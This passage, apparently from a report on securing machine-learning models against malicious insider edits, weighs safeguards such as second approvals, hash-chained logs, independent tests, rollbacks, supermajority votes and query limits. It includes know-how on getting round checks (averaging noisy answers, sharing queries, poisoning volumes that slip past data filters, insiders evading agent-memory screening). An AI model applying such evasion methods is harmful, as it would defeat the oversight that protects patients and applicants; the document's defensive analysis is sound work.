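xAI already reviewed changes to Grok's instructions when someone got round the review, so a safeguard has to be hard to skip. It also has to break some part of the security argument, whether one of the four premises or the assumption that the edited model goes into use.

| Safeguard | Part of the argument it weakens | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
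| Separate approval | The edited model goes into use, and the interface can't tell what the editor wants | Proposed, although at least one company does something similar |
| Tamper-resistant records | The interface can't tell what the editor wants | Seven data scientists tried an ordinary edit history |
| Independent tests | Reviewers miss faults they don't expect | Proposed as a security measure |
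| Reversible releases | None, but they shorten the harm | Honest users had undo in EluciDebug and GAM Changer |
| Pooled feedback | One person can manipulate the model alone | Honest workers judged features together in FIND |
| Limits on queries and precision | None, but they hinder copying and gaming | Proposed |

The participants in these studies were trying to help, so the results can show whether a safeguard is usable but not whether it prevents misuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GAM Changer's protections can't guarantee that nobody will use it to manipulate a model. None of the six safeguards rules out using a tool that removes a model's reliance on a feature to add that reliance instead. Developers can restrict the tool so that it can't add reliance, but then honest users can't add missing knowledge.

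### Approval by a second person

At the bank, the loan officer could propose a smaller penalty for self-employed applicants, and someone in another department would decide whether to use the new model. That person can ask who would benefit from the change and check the answer, which the software can't do.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release and that someone independent confirm that the released model is the one they approved. Otherwise someone could get approval for one model and install another. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests an alarm for unusual cases of someone putting an experimental version into use. The alarm could also reveal that an employee had skipped the approval.

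One data scientist in the GAM Changer study worked with a legal compliance team that inspected each model's behaviour and decided which features it could use. But the same study shows that edits can be hard to review. Participants edited a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway. One said that other features already covered inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. An approver who saw only the new scores couldn't tell these reasons apart, or rule out that the editor was trying to help a friend who had no debt.

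Separate approval also fails if the editor and approver collude, or if the approver works for the editor and is afraid to refuse. Executives who can override the process are the hardest to guard against.

### Records that the editor can't rewrite

*Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) recommended recording who changed a model and how. GAM Changer keeps such a history, and one participant thought it would help his company's auditors, but he also worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool runs in the editor's browser, and the editor saves the history along with the model, so a dishonest editor would control the record of their changes.

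One way to expose tampering is to give each entry a code that depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. If the officer rewrites entry 40, its code changes, and so does every later one. A colleague who has kept a copy of the latest code elsewhere can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches the copy. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that lets people write data once and never alter it.

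Digital signatures add proof of who approved a file. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes signing datasets, software and models so that people can trace a model back to its sources. *Sentry* (2025) checks signatures when a computer loads a model or dataset, which catches tampering that happened in storage or in transit. However, it assumes that the people who sign are secure, so the loan officer's edit passes the check if he has permission to sign.

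Records therefore mainly help people investigate misuse, though they may also deter people who expect an investigation. *SecMLOps* (2026) recommends reviewing the logs regularly, since even a perfect record of a harmful edit doesn't help if nobody reads it.

### Tests on data the editor did not choose

GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy, but the user supplies the test examples and may take them from the training data. A malicious user could choose examples on which an edit looks harmless. To prevent this, someone other than the person editing the model has to keep the test data and run the test after the edits are finished.

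The test also has to cover the people an edit affects. The pneumonia model predicted a sharp drop in risk for patients over 100, and the team working with GAM Changer raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy on 5,000 patients fell by only 0.0004, which is two patients. But the edit affected just 28 patients, so the model became wrong about one in 14 of them. Women were overrepresented among those 28.

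This edit was made in good faith, and the researchers knew where to look. A tester who doesn't know whom an edit targets has to search much more. The sepsis model includes 83 keywords that may appear in a child's record, which make 3,403 possible pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, about 170 pairs would look suspicious. A more efficient method is to run the old and new models on the same records and examine every prediction that changed. Even this method will miss an edit aimed at people who don't appear in the test data.

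Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking data filters by planting known malicious samples. A bank could check its approvers the same way by occasionally sending them a harmful edit and recording whether they reject it. This would measure how often approvers miss manipulation. The security argument currently relies on inferring that rate from experiments on other tasks.

### Returning to an earlier version

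Reversible releases help only after someone notices a problem. *SecMLOps* recommends preparing "safe mode" models that give up some performance for security and can replace a compromised model in an emergency.

Restoring an old version can also remove legitimate edits. If the officer made edit 40 of 60, going back to version 39 also removes the 20 later edits, and someone has to decide which of them to reapply. In a model made of separate curves, the bank may be able to reverse edit 40 alone. Reversing a single change is much harder after a neural network has been retrained, because the later training started from the altered version.

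A manager could misuse a rollback by restoring an old version of the model to bring back a pattern that the hospital had deliberately removed. Requiring approval for every rollback prevents this but slows the response to a real emergency. One reasonable compromise is to let one person restore an approved version immediately and have a second person review the decision the next day.

### Requiring more than a majority

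The collective feedback that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend is safer against collusion if a change needs more than a simple majority. In the earlier example, in which two of five voters colluded, a bad change passed 49% of the time. If it needed four votes, two of the three honest voters, who each wrongly accept it 20% of the time, would have to make a mistake:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

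The stricter rule also blocks more repairs. Suppose all five voters are honest, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good change. A majority accepts it 94% of the time, but four or more voters accept it only 74% of the time. Under the stricter rule, two colluders who always vote no could also block every repair.

### Limits on queries and precision

Sokol and Flach suggest limiting how many explanations an untrusted user can request from Glass-Box, their loan-explanation system. They also suggest hiding exact thresholds by adding random noise or using vaguer words, but warn that noise may reduce people's trust in the explanations.

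Noise is weak protection by itself. If the system adds new noise to each answer, a person can ask the same question repeatedly and average the results. With n independent answers, the typical error shrinks from σ to

σ / √n

If a single answer about the age limit is typically off by three years, the average of 36 answers is typically off by only half a year. The system therefore has to give the same noisy answer each time or strictly limit the number of questions. Applicants can still get around a limit on questions by sharing their answers.

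These measures make it harder to copy or game a model, but they do little against someone who can already edit it. If people can change a model's outputs without fully understanding it, hiding its workings won't reliably stop them. A tight query limit could also prevent an honest outside auditor from explaining even one output with LIME, which needs many queries for each explanation.

Trusting insiders more than outsiders creates another gap. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a system that screens changes to the stored memory of AI agents. In a simulation, researchers gave a verified insider authority over a growing share of 20 components. The system was designed never to block this insider automatically, but to send dangerous changes to a person for review. As the insider's authority grew, the system accepted more of these changes without review. Accuracy on changes that needed review fell from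 100% to 91% with the best screening method and ended at 2.7% with the worst. The simulation did not involve debugging tools, but a bank that screens its own staff more lightly could have the same problem.

### The cost of checking 10,000 edits

Suppose a company receives 10,000 edits, of which 10 are malicious. An automatic check flags 90% of the malicious edits and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

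malicious edits flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9

honest edits flagged: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Reviewers therefore receive about 509 flagged edits, of which 9 (1.8%) are malicious. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes about 254 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. That is about 28 hours for each malicious edit, assuming reviewers recognise all nine. Because they see more than 50 honest edits for every malicious one, reviewers may also start approving edits without much thought.

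Reducing false flags would help most. If the check wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest edits, reviewers would have about 59 flags to review, which would take about 30 hours. A company could easily achieve this by making the check less sensitive, but that would let more malicious edits through. The example assumes that one edit in a thousand is malicious, and nobody knows the real rate.

### Protecting the most advanced models

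Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations are for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a hospital with a small risk model wouldn't need all of them. They advise developers to protect the systems that store models and data, check the training data, examine the model at every stage of training, and restrict what it can do once it is in use, in case the other measures have failed. This last step includes recording the model's actions, giving it narrow tasks and running it in isolation.

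No single layer of protection is enough, as their calculation for training data illustrates. They start from an experiment in which 250 malicious documents gave language models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The documents contained about 287,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If a filter removes 99.9% of malicious text, an attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, to get the same amount through. That is only 0.00029% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. The illustration is rough because it applies a result from models with up to 13 billion parameters to one with 5 trillion.

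They also make four recommendations to the United States government.

- It should organise exercises in which experts try to break into AI companies and corrupt models. Most of these would use copies of training systems, because an attack on a real training run could cause expensive damage.
- Its standards agency, NIST, should write voluntary security standards, starting with protection against insiders and criminal groups that have up to about $1 million to spend.
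- It should set up a centre where companies and security agencies share information about attacks.
- It should fund research on detecting compromised models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that people can't fully trust.

The exercises could provide some of the missing evidence about people with bad intentions, especially if they included debugging tools.

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of the technical protections impose "significant productivity taxes". For instance, splitting knowledge of the data filters among separate teams makes it harder for an insider to evade them all, but it may also produce worse filters and give more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

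### Reporting insider risk to regulators

Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should report about employees and contractors who might steal, misuse or maliciously modify these models, and organises the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

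For means, developers would report how much more help an internal model gives with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do. For motive, they would describe background checks, violations of security rules, and how many people their insider-risk programme has flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allows. For opportunity, they would report roughly how many people can query a model, train it further or access its parameters, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. They would also describe their logs, approval rules, security tests and past breaches.

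This information would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing the defences publicly could help an insider evade them. Developers would report every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermined their earlier argument that internal use was safe. Delaney and colleagues designed the reports to fit laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. However, they say their proposals on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

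Counting the people with each kind of access would show a regulator whether 20 people or 2,000 could alter a model. But the examples of access levels don't include permission to edit training data, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely route for an attack. The company also writes the report, so dishonest executives could leave things out. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting can't replace technical protections and is useful only if regulators can properly assess what they receive. Because the reports are confidential, patients and loan applicants can't check the company's claims.

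### Tighter or wider access

Safeguards against manipulation also slow honest repairs. Suppose a doctor discovers that a hospital's model underestimates the risk for patients with asthma, and the repair takes two weeks to approve. If the model assesses 15 such patients a week, 30 will receive risk scores that are too low during that time. Affected people outside the hospital may have no way to propose the repair.

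Tighter access is most justified for edits that take effect without review, because each additional editor might make a mistake, act dishonestly or lose a password. Restricting access also takes less work than investigating hundreds of flags.

The case for wider access is that the people a company trusts may miss a fault or have a reason to hide it. A patient, for example, may notice that a record is wrong. If only executives and a few engineers can inspect a model, outsiders have little chance of catching manipulation by those people.

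The hospital can reconcile much of this by widening some permissions and restricting others. Doctors should be able to see explanations, overrule a score for a patient they are treating and propose a repair without waiting for permission. Changing the score for every patient should require a second person and an independent test. Even read-only access to training data needs tighter limits, because the data contains patient records.

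Patients also need a way to report suspected errors and get an answer, even if they can't inspect the model. If a small clinic has only one employee who can edit its model, the second approver has to come from outside, perhaps from another clinic that uses the same model.
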